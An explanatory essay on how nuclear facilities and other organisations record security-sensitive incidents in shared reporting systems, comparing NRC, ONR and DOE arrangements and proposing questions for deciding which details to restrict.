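# Reporting security-sensitive incidents in shared safety systems without disclosing sensitive details

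## Shared incident reporting and the problem of sensitive details

A common reporting system is the single process through which every unit of an organisation records its incidents, near misses and faults and tracks their correction. The US nuclear industry calls its version the corrective action program. The system lets people learn from incidents they didn't see, so it needs many contributors and many readers. Some units, though, protect things that an intruder or a thief would like to know about, and an honest report from one of them may describe exactly where the defences are weak. Plants that make nuclear fuel face this problem acutely because their uranium is both a hazard to workers and a target for theft. Other organisations that hold something worth stealing, including AI developers, face it too.

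### From a report to a trend

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American fuel plants, described the stages in the draft of *Corrective Action Programs for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2014). Anyone on the site who notices a problem, including contractors, records it promptly. Staff judge how serious it is, check whether they must report it to the NRC, and start correcting it. For a serious problem, they also look for the root cause, work out what other equipment or activities it might affect, and take steps to prevent a repeat. Before the plant closes the item, someone verifies that the correction was made and, where warranted, that it worked. The plant also reviews its accumulated items periodically for trends, and a trend can become a new item.

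An entry can concern something as undramatic as a possible gap in a safety analysis. In April 2026 a US fuel plant told the NRC of one involving the cooling-water drain of a sintering furnace, which bakes uranium pellets hard. *Nuclear Fuel Fabrication*, a WISE Uranium Project web page that collects such records, includes the notification. Work in the pelleting area had already stopped for a stocktaking. The plant kept the area shut, entered the condition in its corrective action program and began to investigate.

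The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, describes the ranking in more detail in *Low Level Event and Near Miss Process for Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). At the best power plants, a small group first clarifies the incoming reports and handles anything urgent. A senior manager then chairs a daily meeting that sorts the reports into four priorities. The highest priority requires immediate attention and perhaps a root-cause analysis, while the lowest requires only a database entry. The IAEA's examples of departments that attend include operations, maintenance, engineering, and health and safety, but not security.

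Staff also give each report a code for what happened and, if they know the cause, a code for why. Analysts count the codes but cannot rely on the counts alone, because a plant can tolerate many lighting faults, while even a few problems in controlling the reactor's chain reaction need attention soon.

### Why minor events are worth recording

The IAEA defines a near miss as a significant event that could have resulted from actual occurrences but didn't, only because of conditions at the plant at the time. A low level event is a weakness that did no harm because another barrier held. Plants collect reports of both, and the threshold for reporting is low. For example, a worker who picks up the wrong radiation badge and immediately swaps it probably doesn't need to report the mistake, but one who wears it into the work area should.

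A familiar argument for recording incidents is that warning signs preceded some serious accidents. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a fault in a relief valve misled the operators, and the water level fell until part of the reactor core was uncovered. Plants of similar design had already had trouble with such valves nine times. At Paddington in London, trains passed one signal at danger eight times between 1993 and 1999, and then a collision there killed 31 people. Such histories are easier to piece together after an accident than to act on before it, because someone would have had to pick out the Paddington signal from the 22 with the worst records.

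The IAEA's *Trending of low level events and near misses to enhance safety performance* (2005) makes a better argument, which is statistical. As plants become safer, they have too few serious events to support any conclusion, but they may still have several thousand minor ones per reactor per year. It is harder to establish whether studying minor events leads to fewer accidents. One American utility cut its consequential errors from 3.4 to 0.07 per 10,000 working hours within 18 months, which the IAEA attributes partly to the utility's attention to small events, but this is a single company with nothing to compare it to. The IAEA concedes in its 2012 guide that some practitioners would struggle to give a definitive example of an accident they had prevented.

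Much of any benefit from incident reporting depends on people other than the reporter reading the report. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the relevant experience already existed at other plants. Within one plant, an electrician who reads about a fault in another building can check the same part in his own, and an analyst with all the reports in one database can notice that five departments have the same problem. Responses from readers also encourage staff to keep reporting. The IAEA's list of reasons staff stop reporting includes poor feedback, the belief that nothing will change, and the belief that they can handle the problem alone. Plants therefore share results with staff through shift briefings, information screens and site bulletins.

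Incident reports can be shared widely without including every detail. Plants often remove workers' names from reports of minor events. Two years after a change in Danish law allowed people to report in confidence and without punishment, the number of reported near misses in air traffic control had risen from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Protecting reporters' identities seems to have increased what others could learn.

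### The units that fit badly

The security unit keeps unauthorised people off the site and monitors those allowed in. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, describes this work in detail, including barriers and intrusion detectors around the perimeter, searches of people and vehicles, control of keys and passwords, and armed response. The rule does not cover fuel plants, but their guards have similar duties. It contains both halves of the reporting problem, because operators must use the site's corrective action program to track, trend and correct failures of physical protection, and must also protect their security plans and other security-related information against unauthorised disclosure.

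The NRC's July 2014 guide for fuel plants likewise includes security problems, including those involving information security, among the things staff should report. Following the guide is voluntary, but if a plant adopts it and passes an inspection, the NRC will usually not issue citations for the plant's least serious violations.

The material-accounting unit measures and records the uranium or plutonium on the site, and investigates when the records don't match the stock. The inventory difference is the recorded amount minus the measured amount. It may come from a poor measurement, powder that has settled in a pipe, or theft. The NRC's list of serious conditions puts the discovery of a significant inventory difference in the same line as the theft, diversion or loss of material. Knowing how large a difference the plant tolerates before investigating could help a thief avoid detection.

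These units differ from others because they have to consider an adversary. Telling the whole site about a worn valve doesn't make it more likely to fail, but a gap in a fence becomes more dangerous with each person who learns of it and might use it or tell others.

The word "safeguards" can also cause confusion because its meaning varies by country and field. In US rules it mostly refers to physical protection, so a reactor's Safeguards Contingency Plan is part of its security plans. However, the NRC also inspects fuel plants under a "safeguards" heading that includes material control and accounting. In IAEA and British usage, the word means the measurements, records and inspections used to verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. AI developers use it for technical protections on a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A "safeguards failure" might therefore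 be an unlocked gate at an American reactor, a missing measurement at a British plant, or a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent.

### A failed alarm and its four audiences

Suppose the alarm on the door of a uranium store fails on a Friday evening, and a guard discovers this during a test on Monday morning. An electrician opens the junction box outside the store and finds water in it, because the installer left out a rubber seal. Boxes of the same make hold the wiring for fire detectors all over the site.

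Maintenance staff should hear about the seal today, so that they can open the other boxes. Safety staff should hear about it because a fire detector may be about to go the same way. Neither group needs to know which door it was. An intruder has no use for the seal. He wants the door, the length of time for which the alarm was dead, and whether anyone has repaired it. He would also like to know that nobody tests the alarms at weekends, which remains useful to him after the repair. (The furnace notification of April 2026 named the equipment and traced its drain to a monitored cooling tower, and it is hard to see what harm a reader could do with that.)

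The sensitive details in the invented case are easy to separate from the rest, but those in real cases may not be. If only the uranium stores have that make of box, a warning about the box points to the stores. The sixty hours that the dead alarm went unnoticed are difficult to report in any case. That detail is useful to an intruder, but it is also the most serious lesson of the incident, because a plant that takes a weekend to notice a dead alarm has a fault in its testing that a new seal won't fix.

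A plant can respond by giving different readers different amounts. For the sensitive details the usual test is need to know: a person gets them because the task in hand requires them, and seniority or a general clearance is not enough. The reactor rule applies the same idea to doors, and allows people into protected areas without an escort only if their duties call for it. It also obliges operators to run a programme against insiders, which is a reminder that the thief may already have a badge and a login. Four audiences matter:

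- The whole workforce, contractors included, can learn that water entered a junction box through a missing seal, and what to check.
- Cleared staff who need the rest for their work, such as the guards' supervisor and the investigator, get the door, the times and whatever stood in for the alarm until the repair.
- Regulators and peers are outside the plant, and they do not need the same things. A regulator may want the full account in order to judge the response, while another operator with the same boxes can manage with the fault and the remedy.
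- The public gets the least, and sometimes nothing. When the NRC tabulated events at US fuel plants from 2007 to 2017, the yearly totals added up to 269, and it had left security-related events out of the data altogether.

### Leaking a weakness and hiding a hazard

An arrangement for handling sensitive reports can fail by revealing a weakness that an adversary can use, or by hiding a hazard from people who might have fixed or avoided it. The second kind of failure occurred in 2006, when the public did not hear about a uranium spill at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee.

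Security incidents can go unreported before anyone has decided to keep them secret. A guard who thinks a written report would itself be a risk may have a faulty alarm repaired without reporting it, and the plant's statistics then show no problems in the security unit. The IAEA treats a lack of reports as a trend in its own right, because a department that would be expected to report but doesn't has probably stopped looking for problems or stopped reporting them. The NRC's *Corrective Action Program (CAP) Implementation at Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2014) instructs inspectors to look for events that never reached the program by interviewing staff, reading plant logs and sitting in on planning meetings. Where a plant keeps sensitive items in a separate database, as US guidance permits, inspectors check that it still tracks, trends and corrects them.

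A plant leaks a weakness if it circulates the door number, and hides a hazard if it tells only the guardroom about the missing seal. Both failures are hard to see until someone exploits the weakness or the fire detector fails to go off, and a plant may hide a hazard for years without a complaint. The people who handle reports are unlikely to fear the two equally, because someone who gives away a door number can expect to answer for it, whereas few investigators will trace a fire back to a warning that was never sent. Any arrangement therefore has to consider both what an adversary could do with the text that everyone can read and who would have acted differently after reading the withheld details.

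## Choosing between one system, a split record and separate systems

An organisation can try to avoid both failures in three ways. It can put every incident into one system and protect the sensitive ones with markings and access controls. It can split the record into an open part, which everyone can read in the common reporting system, and a linked restricted part for people with a need to know. Or it can give the security unit its own reporting system. The nuclear sector has examples of all three. The British regulator takes reports of nearly every kind through a single scheme, US rules allow some sites to split their records, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) keeps security incidents apart from the rest. The split record looks best for a site where guards and other staff depend on the same kinds of equipment, though there are hardly any measured results to support the argument for it.

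### What US rules let a site choose

The option to split appears in section 73.1210 of the NRC's regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping of physical security events*. The section deals with lesser failures. In a typical one, an alarm breaks in a way that could have let an intruder in, but guards put a substitute in place within the time that the site's security plan allows. The site must record the failure within 24 hours of discovering it. Paragraph (b)(3) then settles where the record goes:

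- Clause (i) lets the site use a stand-alone log, known as the safeguards event log, or its corrective action program, or both.
- Clause (ii) applies to sites that choose the program. Their entries must hold enough information for staff to track the failure, find trends, monitor performance and carry out corrections.
- Clause (iii) concerns protected contents, including Safeguards Information, a US legal category of unclassified but protected detail about the guarding of nuclear material and plants. A site must create, store and handle such information, and any classified information, under the rules that already apply to it.
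- Clause (iv) lets a site that uses the program "bifurcate" the information. The program keeps what staff need for finding trends, and the site limits access to vulnerabilities to those who need to know about them.

Clauses (ii) and (iii) are in tension. A site can protect sensitive details by leaving them out of its program, but the entries may then contain too little information to show a trend. Clause (iv) offers a way to meet both duties. The NRC's guide to the rule, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2022), describes this as a division between an "uncontrolled" program database and a controlled log.

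The rule also lists twelve kinds of information that a record must include where they apply, such as the time of discovery, the root cause and any earlier failures, but it doesn't assign them to the open or the restricted part. For the dead alarm on the uranium store, the root cause and any earlier failures of the same kind would go in the open part, and the time of discovery in the restricted part. The rule doesn't require a common reference number either, and without one there is no reliable way to match the two parts.

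Section 73.1210 doesn't require records of some of the most serious incidents. If guards don't replace the alarm in time, the site has to notify the NRC, and the section then no longer requires a record. A site that drew its trends only from these records would leave out its worst security failures. The section also mostly excludes lost documents. A different rule covers classified documents, and the NRC dropped a proposal to include lost Safeguards Information because it preferred the procedures already in sites' security plans.

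Many fuel plants also fall outside the rule. The NRC sorts nuclear material into categories, of which Category I most needs guarding, and exempts many holders of the lower categories. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), the notice that introduced the rule, gives low security risk as the reason for the exemption. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium will therefore usually be exempt, but it can still split its records under the NRC's voluntary guidance.

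Power reactors have less freedom, because section 73.55(b)(10) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to use the corrective action program for security failures. Read with section 73.1210, this rule allows a reactor to keep a security log alongside the program but not to rely on the log alone.

The cyber security rule is stricter still. Section 73.77(b), in FindLaw's copy current to January 2025, requires operators to record vulnerabilities, weaknesses, failures and deficiencies in their cyber security in the site's program within 24 hours of discovery, with no option to use a log instead. Operators must also record there the cyber events they have notified to the NRC, whereas section 73.1210 exempts notified physical events from recording. Section 73.77(b) neither mentions nor forbids a split record. An operator may therefore have to enter an unrepaired software weakness in a site-wide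 database within a day of finding it, and must work out for itself how to do so while meeting its general duty to protect security information.

This difference may be due more to timing than to principle. The NRC proposed the cyber and physical rules together in 2011, separated them in December 2013, and completed the cyber rule in November 2015, more than seven years before the physical one.

### Why the NRC allowed the split

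The option came out of a dispute over duplicate paperwork. The safeguards event log had replaced a duty to telephone the NRC about minor security failures within 24 hours. (NRC accounts give both 1981 and 1987 as the date of the change.) Inspectors read the log during visits to judge a site's performance. In 2011 the NRC proposed to keep requiring a separate log, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, asked it to drop the requirement. The institute argued that the log had once been valuable for finding trends, but that every entry now also went into the corrective action program, making the log a burden with no real value.

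In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2022) accepted that many events appeared in both the log and the program. Power reactors had to put security failures into the program, but the security rules for other sites did not necessarily require this. Without the log, some of those sites might have had no obligation to record these failures anywhere, so the NRC refused to abolish it and let sites choose.

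A site that moved everything into a widely readable program would have to remove protected details, and the NRC considered a program unsuitable if this left its entries without enough detail. The NRC gave this as its reason for allowing sites to divide the data between the program and the log.

This reasoning is sound, but the NRC's reply contains no data, such as the number of sites that already split their records, and no example of a trend that a split record had revealed. The 2023 notice estimates the cost of the whole rule, most of which concerns other matters, at about $3 million. The NRC did not estimate the full effects in dollars because it would have had to estimate how often security events happen and what they lead to. That is a reasonable explanation for attacks, which are rare, but a weaker one for missing seals and broken locks, which sites could count.

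Operators' questions about the 2022 guide led the NRC to publish a new edition, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2024). The new edition keeps a section on protecting information in these records.

### One scheme for nearly every incident

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees safety, security, safeguards and the transport of radioactive material in Britain. Under *Process for notifying incidents to ONR* (ONR, 2025), operators report incidents in all four areas through one online portal. Workplace injuries and diseases go through a companion portal. A single definition of "abnormal occurrence" includes equipment failures, near misses and unauthorised acts, whether malicious or not. Operators check each occurrence against a list of 68 categories and report it if any of them applies.

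Each category has a code that begins with two letters. NS stands for nuclear safety, RS for radiological safety, SC for security, SG for safeguards (in the British sense) and TS for transport. HS covers workplace injuries and diseases, and AN covers anything likely to attract national media attention. If an incident has several codes, the operator records them all and meets the shortest deadline. This suits incidents that cross the boundaries between units. For example, a missing container of uranium may turn out to be a case of theft, a mistake in the accounts or a radiation hazard, and the operator can report it without first deciding which.

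ONR's incident form, a backup for when the portal is unavailable, shows how the scheme handles sensitive reports. It has a box at the top for any protective marking and, further down, adjacent boxes for safety, security, safeguards and transport codes. It also has a question about wider implications for other facilities, which encourages a security manager to consider who else has the same equipment. Telephone reports of security incidents, however, follow a separate route. Callers ring the site's nominated inspector during office hours and a duty officer at other times. The number for other incidents is for emergencies only.

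Most of the records go into one ONR database. By exception, ONR may store a document elsewhere and leave a reference to it in the database. If the document is sensitive, this creates a split record within a single scheme, although the procedure doesn't define which documents can be stored elsewhere.

The one difference for security reports that affects learning is that an inspector can sometimes waive the follow-up report. Operators normally send this report after investigating, and it sets out the lessons, including any for other operators. Inspectors can waive it in 8 of the 14 security categories, including unauthorised access to sensitive nuclear information, the UK's legal category of protected nuclear security information. No such waiver exists for nuclear safety, radiological safety or safeguards. The difference may be small in practice, because ONR tells operators to assume that they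 must write the report unless an inspector says otherwise.

The British scheme is a limited precedent for a plant's own system because it governs only what reaches the regulator. ONR intends it to fit in with operators' existing arrangements for recording occurrences, so an operator could keep its guards' reports in a separate database and still comply. Minor faults, which provide most of the material for trends, don't reach ONR through this route. The scheme does show that safety and security incidents can share a definition, a set of codes and a form, but it leaves each plant to decide whether, for example, an electrician can read a guard's report of a broken alarm.

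### Separate systems at the Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy (DOE) uses a system called occurrence reporting for most accidents and faults at the national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites it is responsible for. According to the order behind this system, DOE's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), the aim is to inform the department of events that could harm workers, the public, the environment or its missions, and to help sites learn from each other. DOE also analyses the reports together to find problems that may affect more than one site.

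Most security incidents are reported outside the occurrence system. Under the manual that Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, uses to carry out the order, staff report a security event in the occurrence system only if it also has another consequence that meets one of the order's criteria. They report other security events under a separate plan for "incidents of security concern".

Security events were once a group within DOE's occurrence system. An older DOE notice moved them out to end duplicate reporting and bring all security reports together. DOE did not give secrecy as a reason. The Nuclear Energy Institute also wanted to end duplicate reporting, but it proposed keeping the common program and abolishing the security log.

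The security side has most of the parts of a corrective action program. DOE's *Incidents of Security Concern* (2012) describes a process in which a site assesses the possible damage, notifies those who need to know, checks how far the problem extends and corrects it. Jefferson Lab's *Incidents of Security Concern Program Plan* (2019) follows the same steps. The search for trends came later in at least one place. The procedure for DOE headquarters, *Incidents of Security Concern* (2020), gained a section on tracking and trending in November 2019.

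A separate system also has to keep its own reports consistent, which DOE has had trouble doing. *Incidents of Security Concern Update* (Johnson and Seligman, 2023) proposed clearer definitions and less room for subjective judgement, so that sites would stop reporting similar or even identical security events differently. Separation need not be the cause, since sites can also disagree about categories within a common system. But the inconsistency weakens one argument for separation, that specialists who handle only security reports will classify them better. The details may have changed since, because DOE had by then approved splitting the order that governs these incidents (Hojnacke, 2023, *Security Policy Updates*).

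The boundary is also easy to overlook. In a 2020 description of the occurrence programme, DOE still listed national security and its own security interests among the things that reportable events could harm. A manager who relied on that description might see few security events in the occurrence database and conclude that security was good, when most security events were in another system.

### Comparing the arrangements

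Separate systems make common causes easier to miss, which is the main argument against them. Suppose the uranium store with the dead alarm stood on a DOE site. If the failure had no consequences outside security, Berkeley Lab's rule would keep it out of the occurrence system, and DOE's analysts would not see it when they looked for faults shared between sites. The security investigator would still have to check how far the problem extended, and a thorough investigator would open junction boxes well beyond the guards' own equipment. But that one person would have to think of the fire detectors. With a split record, the electrician who looks after the fire detectors can read about the seal directly.

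The choice is less clear when the aim is to avoid duplicate investigations. Separate systems avoid double reporting when an incident concerns only security, but cause it when the incident also concerns something else. If a patrol car crashes through a fence and its driver is injured, one investigator will want to know how long the gap stayed open and another whether anyone had serviced the brakes. With two systems, they may each interview the driver and recommend conflicting changes. A scheme like ONR's at least begins with one report. A split record can also lead to one investigation, but only if someone is responsible for both parts. If the parts are not linked, the site in effect has two systems and may count the crash twice.

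Separate systems carry the lowest risk of leaks, because fewer people can read the reports and nobody has to write a safe version of each one. A split record depends on somebody choosing the right words for the open part every time, often within 24 hours and before the investigation has shown which details matter. Even a well-written open part reveals that a restricted part exists, and several such entries in one month may suggest that something is wrong. A single system without a split is the riskiest, because one mistake with a marking or an access setting can expose the whole report. Wider circulation adds to the risk. For example, ONR passes details of some incidents to the government's energy department.

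However, separation does not remove the risk of a leak. A database that contains only security weaknesses is an attractive target for theft, and so is the restricted half of a split record. The guards also can't repair everything themselves. Eventually someone will have to send an electrician to fix a door, for example, and if the organisation has no agreed wording for describing the fault, they will probably tell the electrician more than he needs to know.

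The effect on staff's willingness to report is the hardest to judge. A guard may be more willing to report an embarrassing fault if only the security unit will read it. An electrician who finds water in a box may not know whether it counts as a security matter, and with two systems he has to decide before he can report it. Security specialists at DOE sites have differed over how to classify similar events, so he may well choose wrongly. He is also less likely to hear what happened next, which discourages reporting. A split record with a single point of entry seems to suit both, since neither has to choose a system and the guard's details still go to a small group. The Danish experience with air traffic controllers offers some support, but that reform protected the people who reported, which is different from protecting the details of a weak door.

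Neither the NRC's reasons for splitting the record nor DOE's reasons for keeping separate systems include a before-and-after comparison. A site that moved from a separate log to a split record could make one fairly easily by counting the reports from its security unit in the years before and after the change, the faults other units found in their own equipment as a result, and the open entries it later had to withdraw because they revealed too much. Until somebody publishes such figures, an organisation has to choose based on its own incidents.

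The best guide to the choice is how often security failures have ordinary causes. If the past year's security reports are mostly about seals, batteries, software updates and missed tests, other units could use the lessons, and a split record is worth the extra work of writing two parts. If they are mostly about attempted intrusions and suspicious visitors, other units have less to learn, and keeping the reports in a separate system withholds little of use. A separate system also suits incidents whose existence is secret, because the open part of a split record would reveal them. A small site with three security reports a year may not need a second database, as long as the security manager meets the maintenance manager after each one and tells him what to check.

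## Deciding which details to restrict

A site that splits its records has to decide which details of each incident belong in the restricted part. The law settles some of these decisions. For the rest, the site can ask the same few questions about each detail, starting with whether it would help someone get past a protection.

### The legal categories

American nuclear sites handle three kinds of protected information, and the main British category covers much of the same ground.

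| Category | Who decides | What it covers | What access requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information (US) | An authorised government official | Information under government control whose disclosure would damage national security, including weaknesses in protection | Official approval, a signed nondisclosure agreement and need to know |
| Safeguards Information (US) | The NRC sets the criteria, and whoever holds the information applies them | Unclassified detail about how nuclear material and plants are guarded | Need to know and, normally, a background check |
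| Other sensitive unclassified information (US) | The person or office that created it | Personal, proprietary and internal official information | Need to know |
| Sensitive nuclear information (UK) | ONR sets the criteria with a minister's consent, and the author applies them | Uranium enrichment, and activities at civil nuclear premises that an adversary would like to know about | Need to know, and a security clearance where appropriate |

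Plants cannot classify information themselves. The executive order *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) reserves the original decision for the President, the Vice President and officials with specific authority. Such an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The level rises with the damage, from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret. An employee of a licensed plant who writes something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Summarising information that is already classified does not require original classification authority, but the author must carry over the markings. If a guard copies a line from a classified threat assessment into an incident report, part of that report is therefore classified.

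A plant's own incident reports are more likely to contain Safeguards Information. The NRC (2003) gave examples in a reminder to licensees, including the site's security plan, the design of its protection system, the guards' procedures, and uncorrected weaknesses. Sites must handle this information much as they would Confidential material, and a wilful breach of the rules is a felony. Someone responsible for protecting the information decides who has a need to know.

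The NRC revised the rules in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) to prevent accidental release as well as deliberate disclosure. The current text, *Protection of Safeguards Information* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires anyone who produces, receives or acquires the information to protect it. The same section, in FindLaw's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, also allows the NRC to impose different or additional requirements by order.

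The third American category is looser. According to a 2003 NRC chart for the agency's own documents, the originator decides whether to mark something "official use only" or proprietary, and the only requirement for reading it is a need to know. Nobody else has to agree that the marking is justified, which makes this category the easiest to overuse.

British statutes define sensitive nuclear information in several ways. ONR's web page *Sensitive Nuclear Information* defines it plainly as information about activities at civil nuclear premises that would be valuable to an adversary planning a hostile act. A 2018 letter from the business and energy department (BEIS), *Notice to the ONR under Section 71 of the Energy Act 2013*, gave ONR's classification policy legal weight by specifying that any information that needs to be classified under the policy also needs to be protected in the interests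 of national security.

That policy, now ONR's *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024), has two levels that matter for most incident reports:

- OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE:SNI is for details that could cause no more than moderate damage, typically because they affect a single layer of defence.
- SECRET is for details that could threaten life or seriously damage security, typically because they would help an attacker through several layers.

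The author of a document chooses between them. ONR warns that inexperienced staff should not rely on the policy alone, and expects each operator to write a more detailed scheme with examples from its own work. The government note *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2013) says the industry must obtain personnel clearances through ONR.

### Questions to ask of each detail

These categories leave much to judgement. Almost any detail about a nuclear site would have some value to an adversary, including its address, which ONR does not treat as sensitive. The site must restrict any detail that falls within a legal category, whatever its own view. The questions below, based on the rules and ONR's guides, help to decide whether a detail falls within a category and what to do with details that no category clearly covers.

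1. Would the detail help someone steal material, sabotage the plant or get past a protection? If not, go to question 5. The test for Safeguards Information, in the eCFR, is whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to do serious harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. The rubber seal missing from the junction box in the earlier example doesn't come close.
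2. Is the weakness still uncorrected? If so, restrict the detail. The same American rule protects the parts of reports that disclose uncorrected weaknesses, and requires an assessment before a site discloses corrected ones. A new seal, for example, wouldn't correct the lack of weekend tests.
3. Does the detail give a location, a quantity, a response time or a detection limit? If so, restrict it even after the repair, because an intruder can still use it. A British guide to disclosure, ONR's *Finding a Balance* (2014), withholds the armed response times at a site and the size of discrepancy in the stock that sets off an alarm. General versions are usually harmless, and the guide permits the release of a map of the site's boundary.
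4. Is it already public? Restricting something that anyone can see from the road achieves little, so a yes here usually overrides questions 2 and 3. A leak is different, for reasons given below.
5. Would the detail identify a suspect or damage an investigation? If so, restrict it even if it would be useless to an intruder. An entry saying that guards are checking Saturday night's badge records may warn the person whose badge it was.
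6. Would the details left in the open part together reveal one that the site has restricted? If so, reword or remove something.

Leaks complicate question 4 because an official report can confirm a rumour. Under Obama's order, classified information isn't automatically declassified when someone discloses it without authority. ONR observes that published details of nuclear sites become unreliable unless someone updates them, which is a practical reason for caution. An intruder with a five-year-old plan of the stores can't be sure it is still right until he reads an incident report that mentions a door shown on it.

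The same guide also supports some openness, noting that something many people need to know to do their jobs is hardly a secret. The guide mainly concerns release to the public, whereas the open part of a split record goes to the workforce, who already know details such as which building they work in. A site can therefore share some details with its staff that it would withhold from a newspaper, but contractors also read the open part, and an insider can pass it on.

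Question 6 comes last because it can't be answered without a draft of the open part. Suppose the open entry about the seal says only that the box was outside a uranium store. The maintenance schedule shows an electrician at Building 12 that Monday, and a purchase order from the same afternoon lists a new door alarm. Each record is harmless alone, but a reader who finds all three knows which door had the fault. The author therefore has to compare the draft with open records about the same equipment and dates. The author also has to compare it with earlier entries, because a reader who combines a year of camera faults may find that they all lie along one stretch of fence.

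Replacing a sensitive detail with a code doesn't always make it safe to release. ONR advises against releasing inventory records that refer to locations only by code number, even though the key is protected, presumably because someone who knows the site could work out what the codes mean.

This question can justify restricting anything, because almost any detail could reveal something sensitive when combined with others. Obama's order sets a useful limit. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that would itself qualify for classification. Someone at a plant who wants to restrict a detail on these grounds should likewise be able to name the extra fact a reader would learn, such as that the alarm on the Building 12 door was dead, rather than cite a general worry about the bigger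 picture.

### Why whole reports and whole units are the wrong size

Restricting everything from the security unit would hide harmless lessons and miss sensitive details elsewhere, although it would be quicker than assessing each detail. ONR treats non-sensitive reports of lessons learned as falling outside sensitive nuclear information, but recognises that security event reports and investigation reports may fall inside it. Some of the documents most useful to an attacker come from the safety side. A safety case, in which an operator sets out why its plant is safe, can describe the strengths and weaknesses of the structures that contain nuclear material. Under ONR's disclosure guide, that kind of detail is withheld but summaries can be released.

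The type of document is also an unreliable sign of whether it is sensitive. The 2014 disclosure guide withholds testing programmes for intruder alarms, but the 2024 policy lists maintenance schedules and records for security equipment as generally not sensitive. The same policy says inspection reports that reveal vulnerabilities may be sensitive. The report of the dead alarm is a maintenance record that reveals a vulnerability, so somebody has to read it because its title isn't enough to classify it.

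American rules already apply the test to parts of documents. The rule on Safeguards Information refers to "portions" of inspection reports and investigations. Obama's order requires agencies to show which portions of a document are classified. Under the order, if those portions are small, the author should, where practicable, move them to a classified addendum and leave the rest unclassified. This is close to a split record, which suggests that the idea needn't be unusual or specific to nuclear plants.

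Working detail by detail means more decisions, and so more chances to get one wrong. The NRC reported in 2003 that it and its licensees had found several cases of Safeguards Information in uncontrolled plant documents and in documents meant for the public. It didn't say how many documents sites had checked, so the rate of such mistakes is unknown. Still, the cases are a good reason to have a second person read the open part.

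Doubt needs a rule too. Obama's order tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need, and to choose the lower level if the doubt is about the level. But information awaiting a decision gets protection in the meantime. A plant could do the same with its own markings, by restricting a doubtful detail at first and opening it unless someone can describe the harm by a deadline. Thirty days is too long for this when other buildings may have water in their fire detectors, and a day or two is more reasonable. (Details in a legal category stay protected, however long the argument about them takes.)

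### An owner, a reason and a review date

Under Obama's order on classification, when an American official classifies information, the marking must show who made the decision, the reason, and the date or event that ends the classification. The reason must cite one of the order's categories. If the official can't choose an earlier date or event, the classification lasts 10 years, or up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive that long. Officials can't initially set a period longer than 25 years, except in narrow cases such as the identities of human intelligence sources. No information may remain classified indefinitely.

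Most of a plant's restrictions should last only weeks or months, but the plant can still adopt the three requirements. Each restriction's owner should be a named person, or the holder of a named post, with the power to lift it. Without an owner, an electrician who thinks he needs to know more has nobody to ask, and the restriction stays in place after everyone who remembers its purpose has left. The order encourages people who hold classified information to challenge markings they believe are wrong, and requires agencies to protect them from retribution. The same arrangement would make sense inside a company.

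The reason for restricting a detail should describe the harm. "Security" is too vague because it could apply to anything the guards write. If the reason is "identifies a door whose alarm is not working", someone else can check it and can see that the restriction can end once the alarm works again.

Restrictions need a review date because the answers to the questions can change. For example, the alarm may start working, the investigation may close, or the operator may move the uranium to another building. Often it makes sense to review a restriction after a particular event, such as the repaired alarm passing its test. But repairs can be delayed, so the restriction also needs a calendar date on which its owner has to review it even if the event hasn't happened.

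These requirements don't guarantee good decisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a US Air Force notice of August 2026 described high error rates and frequent overclassification in a system where hundreds of officials can classify information. Those officials already had to give a reason and an end date. The notice attributed these problems to outdated programs, but it seems just as likely that people learn to fill in the boxes without thinking. Plants should expect some similar problems, and the owner's manager should periodically read a sample of the reasons.

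### Reasons that do not count

Obama's order forbids officials to classify information, or to keep it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency
- restrain competition
- prevent or delay the release of information that doesn't need protection for national security.

The ban already covered breaches of law, inefficiency, error and embarrassment in the 1982 order, *Classifications of National Security Information*. It applies only to official classification, so a company that marks its own reports "restricted" needs a similar ban in its procedures. ONR similarly advises British operators not to withhold figures from their material accounts solely because publication would embarrass them.

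The first item on the American list covers the most common form of legal exposure, though the list doesn't use that term. A plant that missed a required test may fear a fine if the regulator finds out, but that fear is no reason to restrict the date of the test. Lawyers may have separate grounds for keeping their advice confidential, in which case the record should give those grounds, because a security marking would mislead later reviewers.

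A detail can be both embarrassing and sensitive, like the sixty hours for which the alarm was dead. One check is to ask whether the site would have put the figure in the open part of the report if the guards had found the fault in ten minutes. If so, the site may be restricting it out of embarrassment, but this isn't conclusive, because an intruder learns more from a long delay than from a short one. A better test is whether the weakness has been corrected. Once guards test the alarms every day, the sixty hours mostly describes a routine that no longer exists, and a manager who still wants to restrict the figure should have to give another reason.

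### Severity is a separate question

The most severe incidents sometimes need the most secrecy, but not always. Severity depends on what happened or nearly happened, while sensitivity depends on what a reader could do with the description.

ONR's *Notification Guidance for Nuclear Security Incidents* (2025) has four severity ratings. A "major" incident involves an incursion or other malicious activity, or the compromise of all the key protections, with a potentially serious result. A "minor" one leaves the protections broadly effective, and some incidents rate "none". If protesters climb a fence in front of television cameras, operators might well have to rate the incursion as major, although millions of people have seen how it happened. A security camera that loses its picture for four minutes each morning, when the sun strikes the lens, may be a minor fault because other cameras cover the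 same ground, but the time and place would still interest an intruder.

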